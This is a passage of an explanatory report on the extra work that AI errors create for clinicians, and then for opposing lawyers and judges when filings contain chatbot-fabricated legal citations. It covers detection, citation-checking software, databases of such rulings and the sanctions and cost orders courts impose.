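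The effects were larger among doctors who said they welcomed what patients learn elsewhere, which suggests that these doctors were agreeing to requests. Doctors found patients who had prepared with a chatbot easier to communicate with and clearer about their symptoms, but less inclined to follow advice. Chatbot users made up only about 9% of the visits analysed, so these impressions are based on few encounters. The patients with access were less satisfied and said communication was less smooth, although only 13% of all patients answered the survey.

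### Whether chatbots fill the inbox

Jane Long and colleagues measured the growth in patients' messages in a June 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, using Epic records from more than 2,000 US hospitals. According to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026), messages rose from 0.99 per patient per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Office visits also rose 17%, from 2.37 to 2.77, so the messages did not replace them. The number of patients with an active Epic record grew from 94 million to 140 million, according to NYU Langone Health, so total messages nearly quadrupled. Clinics answer most of them unpaid, although some now bill for certain messages.

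Chatbots spread during the same years and may be partly responsible, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. A patient can get a worry from a chatbot, along with advice to ask a doctor about it and a draft of the message.

The rise in patient messages began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT did not start it. Hu and colleagues cite a figure showing that messages increased 157% over earlier levels during the pandemic. *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes another study in which messages rose during the pandemic and stayed high while phone calls settled down.

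In 2024, only 17% of US adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to KFF. By 2026 the share was 29%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. If chatbots were the main cause of the rise in patients' messages, the rise should have been slow at first and then much faster. But Long and colleagues wrote that messages "increased gradually", in a passage quoted by Healthcare Dive. Chatbots could still have contributed in the later years, perhaps as the effect of the pandemic faded.

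Faster access to test results may be driving both trends. US law gives patients immediate online access to their results, so they often read them before a doctor has called. In KFF's 2026 poll, 28% of people who used AI for health gave this as a major reason. A patient who sees an unexplained abnormal result might well message the clinic with or without a chatbot.

The *JAMA* study does not identify messages that patients wrote with AI, and apparently no published study does. Nobody knows how much of the inbox is due to chatbots, or whether they add to it on balance. Someone who gets a good explanation of a lab result from a chatbot may not write to the doctor.

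Counting messages also misses their length, which AI can increase. British general practices now receive AI-written complaints of seven pages or more and legal threats of up to 25 pages, according to Pulse's *Patients using AI to send legal letters to GP practices*. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, told a conference that staff read the whole letter and then probably have to ask the patient what the complaint is, "kind of doubling that workload". Some letters contain legal arguments that may not exist.

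Staff can sometimes tell that AI wrote a complaint because the sender has left the chatbot's advice in the text, according to Medical Protection's *Medics seeing surge in AI-generated complaints, says indemnity body*. Some of its members now set a word limit. That leaves the sender to shorten the letter, which takes seconds with the same chatbot. But Medical Protection hears from doctors in trouble, and it has published no count of these letters.

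### What patients and clinicians gain

A prepared patient can save a doctor time. In Zocdoc's survey, 77% of providers reported more thoughtful questions from patients who use AI. Chen and colleagues cite a trial in which a chatbot shortened specialists' consultations by taking the patient's history, suggesting a diagnosis and ordering tests before the visit. The care provider, not the patient, had chosen that chatbot and built it into the workflow.

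Google tested a structured chatbot designed to help patients prepare for medical visits. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared it with a plain chatbot built on the same model, in 866 conversations with 802 US adults. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 74% felt prepared for their visit with the structured chatbot, compared with 57% with the plain one. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with those of the clinicians who reviewed the conversations, so patients' feeling of being prepared is weak evidence that they were. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study did not test whether either version works better than a handwritten list of questions.

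Patients with a chatbot may also catch clinicians' mistakes. In Sichuan, prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell mainly among doctors who had prescribed it more than their departmental colleagues before the trial. Overprescribing is well documented in China, so patients were probably better off without some of the lost prescriptions. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that others were appropriate.

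Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey in which 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a healthcare visit in the past 30 days, and 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Patients are poorly placed to judge whether they need a visit or a test, and some of the skipped visits will have been needed.

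Many people who ask a chatbot about their health could not easily see a doctor instead. In KFF's 2026 poll, 18% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figure was 38%. In a British survey from the same month, reported by Pharmacy.biz, 15% had asked a chatbot instead of arranging to see a GP, nearly a quarter of them because of long waits. Laura Adams, an adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, says chatbots are "better than nothing" in this situation. If such a patient later reaches a clinic, correcting the chatbot may take ten minutes, but the months without care could have been worse.

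### The data a net figure would need

By a rough calculation, longer visits could easily cancel out the time clinicians gain when chatbot users skip appointments. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about their health. If 14 of them skip a 15-minute visit, as in the Gallup survey, clinicians gain 210 minutes. If 58 see a clinician, as in KFF's poll, the gain is gone once their visits run an average of about three and a half minutes longer. If visits run over by as much as Wachter's, 21 of them are enough to use up the gain.

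The two surveys cover different periods, and the calculation treats every skipped visit as needless and leaves out the visits that chatbots prompt. *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, in the newsletter youcanknowthings, describes a test in which OpenAI's health chatbot recommended an appointment in 64.8% of the cases where staying at home was right. The chatbot also underestimated the urgency of half the emergencies, and a patient who follows that advice may need far more care later.

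A proper net figure would need a trial that randomly gives some patients a chatbot and others none, then follows both groups for several months. Researchers would have to time the visits, count the messages and their length, and record tests and later visits, including emergency ones. Independent doctors would have to judge which tests and visits were unnecessary, since the records alone can't separate work caused by chatbot errors from good care. Random assignment would also address the problem of patients hiding their chatbot use, because researchers could compare the groups without asking anyone what they had consulted.

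It would be difficult to find patients for the group without a chatbot. Chen and colleagues worked with a largely rural population that had little experience of AI. In the United States, where a third of adults already ask chatbots about their health, many patients assigned to go without one would use one anyway, so the trial would understate both the costs and the savings.

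## The work a fabricated citation makes for opponents and judges

Correcting an AI error leaves a better record in court than in medicine, where a doctor who talks a patient out of a chatbot's advice usually doesn't document it. In court, the false citation is in a signed document, the other side answers in writing, and the judge often explains in a public ruling what went wrong. These documents show what people had to do about the error, though rarely how long it took.

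### From the brief to the ruling

In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a product liability case in a Pennsylvania federal court, the plaintiff's lawyer cited a 2019 decision called *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* The citation included a docket number, an exact date and a number from Westlaw, a major subscription database of American law. But the Westlaw number belongs to a New York case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*, according to the Princeton study *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026).

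An opposing lawyer who looks up the number learns at once that something is wrong, but can't yet tell that *Tinch* is invented, because the number could be a mistake. The lawyer next searches for the name, then for versions of it with the abbreviations spelled out or one party missing, then for the docket number. If these searches fail, the lawyer can try Lexis, Westlaw's main competitor, and then the Pennsylvania court's records.

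The opposing lawyer then has to tell the judge, listing the missing cases and describing the searches. A law clerk, who can't take one side's word for it, repeats the searches. *Fake Case Citations Land Two Attorneys in Hot Water Over AI Misuse* describes a Texas contract dispute in which neither the opposing lawyer nor the appeals court could find four cited cases. The judge gave the lawyer who had cited them ten days to produce them, which was sensible because anyone who has read a case can print it in minutes.

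A side that tries to explain or correct its fabricated citations can create more work by citing new fake cases. In a New York foreclosure appeal described by NYSBA, the bank's lawyers found six invented cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. Its reply brief admitted "a serious error" but added more, bringing the total to 23. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group also filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. After a first fabrication, opponents have good reason to check every later filing from the same side in full.

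The judge still has to decide what to do about the lawyer, which may require ordering an explanation, holding a hearing and writing a decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes a New York magistrate judge, Lee Dunst, who found five invented cases in one motion. He wrote that he had to survey the case law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware court found false authorities in a 2025 brief and did not rule on the lawyers' conduct until the following year.

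Nobody appears to have published measurements of how many hours a single incident takes. The closest substitute is the money courts award to opponents for their time. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that discovered their fake citations. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, that would cover 119 hours. A typical incident probably takes far less, because Bloomberg Government presents this award as an example of the largest ones, and such awards can cover motions and hearings as well as searches. Judges and clerks don't bill by the hour, so there isn't even a rough estimate of their time.

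### Proving that a case does not exist

A lawyer looking up a real case usually finds it on the first attempt, but when the case is invented, nothing turns up to end the search. The lawyer stops when more looking seems pointless, and by then needs to be sure enough to accuse another lawyer of making up law.

Honest mistakes make it harder to be certain that a citation is fabricated. Liu and colleagues ran software over excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and found more than ten human errors. One brief, described in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, placed a real case in volume 216 of the reports instead of volume 276. A lawyer who treated every failed lookup as proof of fabrication would have wrongly accused that brief's author.

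The effort and expense of proving that a case doesn't exist also depend partly on how a country publishes its law. CourtListener, a large free collection of US court decisions, returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations in the Princeton test. The US federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so one Canadian tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

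Finding a case in a legal database has not always proved that the case was real. The judge in *Mata* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his ruling as an example. A law librarian recalls in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the invented decision's full text, with working links to its citations. Both companies removed it within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss fake citations.

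Newer models have also made the searches harder by citing less well-known cases. An experienced judge recognises a landmark case on sight but has to look up an obscure one, whether it is real or not. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT. The oldest mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. Newer versions also put more citations in each document.

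### Real cases with false contents

If a lawyer misdescribes a real case, a search will find the case, and someone has to read the decision to discover the error. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, another Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about what a plaintiff must show in a defamation claim, but the decision contains no such rule. An opponent has to read the whole decision to be sure of that, because the court could have made the point in words that a text search would miss.

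A false quotation is easier to settle, since the words are either in the decision or not, but removing it may not solve the problem. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were fake. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, so someone still had to read the cases and compare them with the filing.

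A single brief often contains several kinds of error. In an Arizona dispute over disability benefits, the judge found 12 of a brief's 19 citations "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", according to Cronkite News. Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a public database of such rulings, lists three fabricated cases, five false quotations and six misrepresented cases in that brief. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed most of these errors.

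Errors in describing real cases may be becoming the main problem. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that AI errors are now often false quotations or misstatements (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If lawyers stop citing invented cases but keep misdescribing real ones, opponents could face fewer errors but spend longer on each.

Judges increasingly expect opponents to do this reading. An *ABA Journal* article from June 2026, excerpted by the ethics blogger Currier, reports growing criticism of "non-offending counsel" in cases with AI errors. An opponent who skips this reading to save a client money may now annoy the judge.

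### What the database counts

Most figures on the size of the problem come from Charlotin's database. He started it in April 2025, after noticing while teaching that there was little data on AI errors in court. It held about 712 decisions from around the world in late December 2025, and Bloomberg Government reported that about 90% of them dated from 2025. The count reached 1,352 in late April 2026 and 1,398 by 8 May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November.

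Each entry in Charlotin's list is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on invented material. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some rulings where he judges that suspected AI use belongs in the list. In many entries, the AI use is only implied.

The count therefore leaves out many fake citations, including those that nobody notices, those in cases that settle before a ruling, and those a judge silently ignores. One entry can also cover many errors. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) found at least 211 invented cases across 111 decisions. In 54 of those decisions the court did not name the fakes, so the real total is probably higher. Zheng is building a citation checker and Charlotin has built one, so both stand to gain from concern about the problem, although Charlotin plays the problem down.

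Some of the growth comes from better detection and reporting. Judges and opponents have learned what to look for, and opponents now know that they can ask for their fees. Readers send cases to Charlotin, who uses automated tools to extract the details. US courts also publish more than most, which helps explain why 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

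The growth seems to have stopped in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools.

These quarterly figures will probably rise, because Charlotin often learns of decisions late. He had counted 712 decisions by the end of 2025, but subtracting the quarterly figures from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026, about a third more. If the third-quarter figure rose by a similar proportion, it would exceed the first quarter's. Rulings also come months after the filings they concern, so the latest figures partly reflect models that people used last year or early this year. Cases have probably levelled off, but it is not yet certain that they have fallen.

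The Princeton results also complicate the explanation. About 25% of the citations from early free versions of ChatGPT were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Charlotin could still be right about 2026, since Liu and colleagues tested no later version.

He told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". In June 2026 about 720 of his cases came from US federal courts, which had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Even if courts had missed nine out of ten fabrications, only a small share of litigation would be affected. But opponents and clerks cannot tell in advance which briefs contain fabrications, so they also check some briefs whose citations are all real.

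### Who files them

People without lawyers account for most of the known cases. In October 2025, Cronkite News found 324 US cases in the database, of which 189 came from self-represented litigants, 128 from lawyers and two from judges. By June 2026 there were 1,058 US cases, and the UNC Law Library put the split at about 60% self-represented litigants and 40% lawyers, almost the same as before.

The imbalance is greater in Canada, where self-represented litigants filed the fakes in 87 of the 111 decisions. Macintosh Zheng's search covered administrative tribunals as well as courts, and people often appear before tribunals without a lawyer. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, kept by the barrister Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Most of these also involve people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

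Self-represented litigants are badly placed to check their own filings because they rarely have Westlaw or Lexis, and many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Ontario requires parties to certify that their citations are authentic, but Macintosh Zheng points out that someone who trusts the chatbot will sign in good faith. The other side and the court then have to check the citations. When a lawyer cites fake cases against a self-represented opponent, that opponent may be unable to check them, which leaves only the court to catch them.

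Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases, involving 129 law firms and other offices, from a copy of the database made on 9 October 2025. Half of the 129 were lawyers practising alone, another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000. Most US law firms are small, so these figures don't show that their lawyers are more careless. Small firms may also have less help with checking and fewer ways to keep a mistake out of a published ruling.

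The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases and the defendant's in 31%, so the defence more often had to do the extra checking. Only 34 of the cases named a tool. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's own AI tools and three involved Lexis's, so paying for a specialist product did not remove the risk.

Some lawyers may not have set out to use AI. A British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. It apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary web search, according to a November 2026 *Guardian* report excerpted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

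### Errors in the decision itself

A false citation causes much more work once a judge has adopted it. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence in Georgia for shooting a driver she had chased after a hit-and-run. When she asked for a new trial, the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft a brief opposing the request and did not check the citations. Leslie also drafted the order denying the request, and the trial judge issued it in September 2025. The state supreme court describes what followed in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026).

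The justices raised the problem themselves at the end of oral argument in March 2026. Law & Crime reports that the chief justice listed at least five citations to nonexistent cases in the order and five more to cases that did not support it. The court gave the state ten days to explain. Leslie then admitted to 12 more bad citations in her trial court papers and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. The justices went through the papers again and found at least one bad citation she had missed.

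In May the court wrote that the filings had "sidetracked" it from deciding Payne's appeal and had taken "significant time and resources". It vacated the order, suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new ruling that neither side's lawyers had drafted. Payne's lawyers had argued an appeal that ended without a decision on its merits. Payne has to wait for the new ruling, and if she loses, she may have to start the appeal over.

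Busy judges often sign orders that lawyers have drafted, which saves time only if the judge can trust the draft. In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted the order that cited fictitious cases, according to *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. Georgia's supreme court now urges trial judges to review such drafts assuming AI may have helped write them, and that review uses up some of the time saved.

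Judges' offices have made the same mistake. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order containing false information from the AI search tool Perplexity and blamed a clerk. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion after a lawyer told the court it contained invented quotations. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitral award because of such errors, leaving others to redo the work.

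### What automatic checkers catch

Software can take over part of the search. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of real appeal briefs, half of which they altered to contain an error, and 300 AI-written summaries of cases. They then let AI models search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5, released in 2025, caught the most errors overall. Its results differed by type of error:

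| Error | What the checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | Over 80% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | A database lookup | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The decision with its official page numbers | 52.8% |
| The quotation is altered | The text of the decision | 95.2% |
| The holding is misstated | An understanding of the decision | 83.2% |

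Page numbers were the software's weak point mainly because free databases often lack them, so a better model alone wouldn't fix the problem. Once it had the text, the software easily caught altered quotations, which are tedious for a person to check. The results may overstate how well it detects non-existent cases, because the researchers made up those citations by naming series of law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series.

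False alarms are the larger problem. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. A clerk who received ten flags would have to look up all ten to find about four errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Errors are presumably much rarer in ordinary briefs than in the test, so a larger share of flags would be false in practice.

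The software also had trouble establishing that a case did not exist. When a search found nothing, GPT-5 often repeated it instead of concluding that the citation was false, and it repeated a citation lookup in 39.7% of its runs. It used an average of 15 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

Stronger models are now available and would probably do better than those tested. A checker still saves the most work if the person filing the brief runs it first, because that person can fix a bad citation before anyone else has to search for it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen papers at or before filing. That could spare opponents many searches, but the court would have to treat a failed lookup as a reason to check further, not as proof of fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the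 weaker models in the test, wrongly flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. A self-represented litigant who had correctly cited one of those cases might have no affordable way to show that it exists.

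## Who pays once a fabricated citation is found

A lawyer who spends ten hours checking invented cases in an opponent's filing can ask the judge to make the other side pay for that time, and sometimes the judge does. Doctors have nobody to bill for the ten minutes they spend correcting a chatbot's advice. Court orders to pay matter most in the United States, where each side normally pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. Without an order, the client of the lawyer who checked the cases pays for the work.

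Most of the penalties available to a judge pay the opponent nothing. A fine goes to the court or the state. Striking the brief removes it from the case, and can add to the opponent's work because a replacement brief needs a new answer. A judge can also dismiss the case or refer the lawyer for professional discipline. A cost order does compensate the opponent, by making one side, or its lawyer, pay the other side's legal expenses. The Oregon Court of Appeals warns people who use AI that it may respond to fabrications by imposing a fine, ordering costs, striking the brief or dismissing the case.

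### What opponents have recovered

In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal from April 2026, Chief Judge Lagesen (2026) found that six of the nine cases in the opening brief either lacked the quotations attributed to them or did not support the points made. The opponent's lawyer had already searched for the nonexistent quotations, reread cases looking for rules that were not in them, and answered the brief. The court struck the brief, allowed a new one, and ordered the lawyers responsible to pay the opponent $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work.

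Most of those hours went into writing the answer, which the opponent would have needed even if every citation had been real. But the opponent now has to write a second answer, to the new brief. The lawyers who caused this pay for one of the two answers, so the award probably comes close to the extra cost.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in a group of appeals arising from a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. A footnote in the city's brief had alerted the judges, who ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority they had cited. The lawyers replied that the order was void, partly because no judge had signed it, so the court had to check every citation itself.

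Bush ordered Irion and Egli to repay the opponents' legal fees for all three appeals, pay double the opponents' costs, and pay the court $15,000 each. The opponents claimed no costs, which are items such as court fees and copying, so doubling them added nothing. The legal fees came to $26,315.09, according to *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* by the law firm Dinsmore, although UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts them above $30,000. Dinsmore also gives the fine as $45,000 per lawyer, but the opinion sets it at $15,000 each for the three appeals together. Bush considered the appeals almost entirely frivolous, so the fees cover all the opponents' work on them and are a poor measure of what the fake citations alone cost.

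The Oregon penalties above $100,000 come from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $15,500 and awarded the opponents $94,704.38 in fees and costs. A local lawyer who had sponsored Brigandi in the Oregon court had to pay 15% of the award because he had not meaningfully taken part in the case, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge as calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

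An award helps the recipient only if the lawyer pays it. Brigandi had not paid his fine by June 2026, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), and the plaintiffs have since appealed. In October, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

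The New York case is probably the one Judge Katherine Polk Failla described in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Steven Feldman, who represented one of many defendants in a trademark dispute, filed a brief with at least 13 invented cases. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found them. Both lawyers wanted the court to dismiss the same complaint, so they were not opponents. Feldman repeatedly asked MacMull to check the corrected draft, which would have meant doing even more of Feldman's work. MacMull refused, and later found another false citation in a further brief.

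Failla struck Feldman's filings and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client could presumably sue Feldman for malpractice. In *Williams*, by contrast, the court refused to dismiss the appeal because nothing indicated that the client had encouraged the use of fabricated law.

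### When the opponent misses the fabrication

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, the California case in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, the opponents won the appeal but did not recover their legal fees. The California Court of Appeal gave two reasons in its opinion. The opponents had not alerted the court to the fabrications, and they had asked for all their fees without filing a sworn statement of the amount. Commentators tend to give only one reason, that the opponents had failed to spot the fabrications. The court still awarded them ordinary appeal costs, and it did not set a rule that an opponent who misses a fabrication can never recover fees.

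The refusal has some logic, since the opponents apparently spent no time looking for fake quotations and so had none to claim for. But they had paid a lawyer to answer an appeal that the court called frivolous, and that expense was the same whether or not the lawyer noticed the fakes.

Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* calls checking the other side's citations "a form of financial self-defense". That is good advice for a single brief with obvious fakes, and a footnote like the one in *Whiting* may be enough to alert the court. But routinely checking every brief is expensive. Suppose looking up the citations in a brief takes two hours and one brief in fifty contains a fabrication. A lawyer who checks every brief spends 100 hours to find one bad one. A cost order can cover the two hours spent on that brief and the time spent proving the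 problem to the judge, but the clients in the other cases pay for the remaining 98 hours.

Lawyers would read some of those cases anyway, so AI has not added all 98 hours. But lawyers have an incentive to check more, and a cost order covers only the checks that find a problem.

### Who pays for the judge's time

In *Noland*, the judges had to search for the fabricated authorities and then research the issues without usable help from the brief. The $10,000 fine they imposed went into the court's general fund. Nobody had timed the work on the case, and the judges based the amount on earlier fines for frivolous appeals. Those fines had ranged from $6,000 to $12,500 by 2013 and generally reflected the court's estimated cost of handling such an appeal.

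The costs are broken down more fully in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California. Part of the case was being handled by a special master, someone a court appoints for such work, usually at the parties' expense. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to produce an outline and sent it to a second firm, whose lawyers put the research into a brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. The brief had nine erroneous citations in ten pages, and the firms had to pay $26,100 for the special master's fees and $5,000 towards the defence's costs, according to *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors* (Mealey's, 2025).

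The charge for the special master was about five times the $5,000 awarded to the defence. The charge may include work the special master would have done anyway, and the defence may have spent more than it was awarded. Given the size of the gap, though, taxpayers may lose as much as the opposing party, or more, when a judge on a public salary does the same work.

Courts divide the money very differently:

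| Case | To the court or special master | To the opponent | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | $26,100 | $5,000 | Brief struck |
| *Noland* | $10,000 | Ordinary appeal costs only | Decided on the merits |
| *Couvrette* | $15,500 | $94,704 | Plaintiffs' claims dismissed |
| *Whiting* | $30,000 | $26,315 | Decided on the merits |
| *Williams* | Nothing | $8,044 | Brief struck, new one allowed |

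In *Williams*, Lagesen acknowledged that fabrications take time from other people's cases but ordered no payment to the court, because the award to the opponent was already significant and the lawyer seemed unlikely to do it again. If a court has to choose, compensating the opponent seems right, because the opponent is a private person with a bill to pay and a fine does not give time back to the people whose cases had to wait.

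### How often courts order money

Large awards attract attention, but they are unusual. In April 2026, one page of the database kept by Charlotin listed 50 decisions from around the world, dated 4 to 17 November 2025. Self-represented litigants had filed the false material in 29 of them and lawyers in 19. The outcomes were:

| Outcome recorded | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
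| Ordered to pay money | 1 | 3 |
| Warning or admonishment only | 10 | 3 |
| Order to explain, no result yet | 1 | 3 |
| Discipline, contempt or a similar order | 0 | 4 |
| Case dismissed | 1 | 1 |
| No outcome recorded | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 19 |

In the other two decisions, a German expert witness lost their entire fee, and a higher court quashed a Colombian judge's order.

The one self-represented litigant who had to pay owed $100. Of the three lawyers who had to pay, one in Colorado owed $28,000, including $25,000 for costs, and one in Jerusalem owed 4,000 shekels. The database lists only a one-dollar placeholder for the third, in Texas. Two weeks of decisions is a small sample, and some of the orders to explain may have led to payments later.

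A larger count by Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, produced similar results in October 2026. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 (27%) had a dollar figure above $1. The median amount was $3,000, well below the $8,044 that the court awarded in *Williams*. The figures combine fines with cost orders, so opponents received money in fewer than 27% of the entries unless many awards are missing from the database.

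Whether anyone pays depends largely on the judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes three rulings from the same week in July 2026. A Texas bankruptcy judge awarded $29,877 for 44.6 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time. A Michigan judge found that a government lawyer had cited a case that did not exist, but imposed no penalty. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations and wanted sanctions.

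### Whether the penalties deter

Bush justified the fines in *Whiting* partly by arguing that smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", since the cases kept coming. Vaquill AI's count of US decisions involving lawyers supports the claim that cases kept coming. The count was 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

But the count could rise even if penalties deter some lawyers, because more lawyers use AI each year and detection has improved. Measuring deterrence would require knowing what share of AI-assisted briefs contain fabrications, which nobody knows. It is also too early to judge the six-figure awards, which date from 2026, because rulings lag behind filings. Fear of penalties may have helped the worldwide count level off this year, although Charlotin mostly credits better models.

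A penalty can only deter people who know about the risk. The lawyer in *Noland* told the court that he had not known AI could invent authorities, and the court published its opinion as a warning to others like him. Lawyers who do know may simply treat a predictable fine as a business expense. The Oregon Court of Appeals adopted a list of fines after *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), which dealt with a brief full of invented law. According to Vaquill, the list sets $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The federal judge in *Couvrette* used the list to calculate a fine of $15,500, but added the opponents' legal fees because a lawyer might decide that outsourcing research to a chatbot was worth the listed fine.

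He was right to add them, and not only for deterrence. A charge per citation is unrelated to the opponent's bill, because one misdescribed case may take longer to disprove than five invented ones.

Some lawyers keep submitting false material even under threat of sanctions. Failla found that Feldman's response to her first order contained another false quotation. Suspension may stop such lawyers more effectively than monetary sanctions, since a suspended lawyer cannot file anything. In March 2026, a federal court in Alabama suspended one lawyer for three months and awarded his opponents more than $47,000, according to UIC Law Library.

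Courts often reduce penalties for lawyers who admit the problem quickly. An early admission is a good reason to lower a fine, because it spares everyone further searches, but a weaker reason to lower a cost order, because the opponent has already done the work. In *Williams*, the court treated the two separately, imposing no fine but ordering full payment of the opponent's fees.

### Litigants without a lawyer

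Self-represented litigants file most of the known fabrications but almost never pay for them, so their opponents usually bear the cost. Some opponents can easily afford this. In one of the 50 decisions, a man suing Citibank cited several cases that did not exist. The bank's lawyers discovered this, the man apologised, and the judge dismissed his complaint but decided against sanctions, partly because he thought they would be disproportionate. In other cases on the same page, the opponent appears to be another individual, for whom a few extra hours of a lawyer's time may be a serious expense.

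There are good reasons for leniency. Many of these litigants cannot afford a lawyer or a legal database, and Liu and colleagues point out that the instructions courts write for them do not cover AI inventing citations, citing New Jersey's December 2024 guide as an example. It is hard to justify a large bill for a mistake that the court never warned about and the litigant had no practical way to detect. A cost order against someone with no money would also not help the opponent much.

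A warning the first time and a charge the second would be fairer, provided the warning comes with a free way to check citations. Judges could also set the charge according to what the person can pay. The Sixth Circuit made a similar allowance for the lawyers in *Whiting*, who could file a sworn statement if they were unable to pay. None of these decisions required the company that built the AI tool to pay anything.

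### Certificates and disclosure

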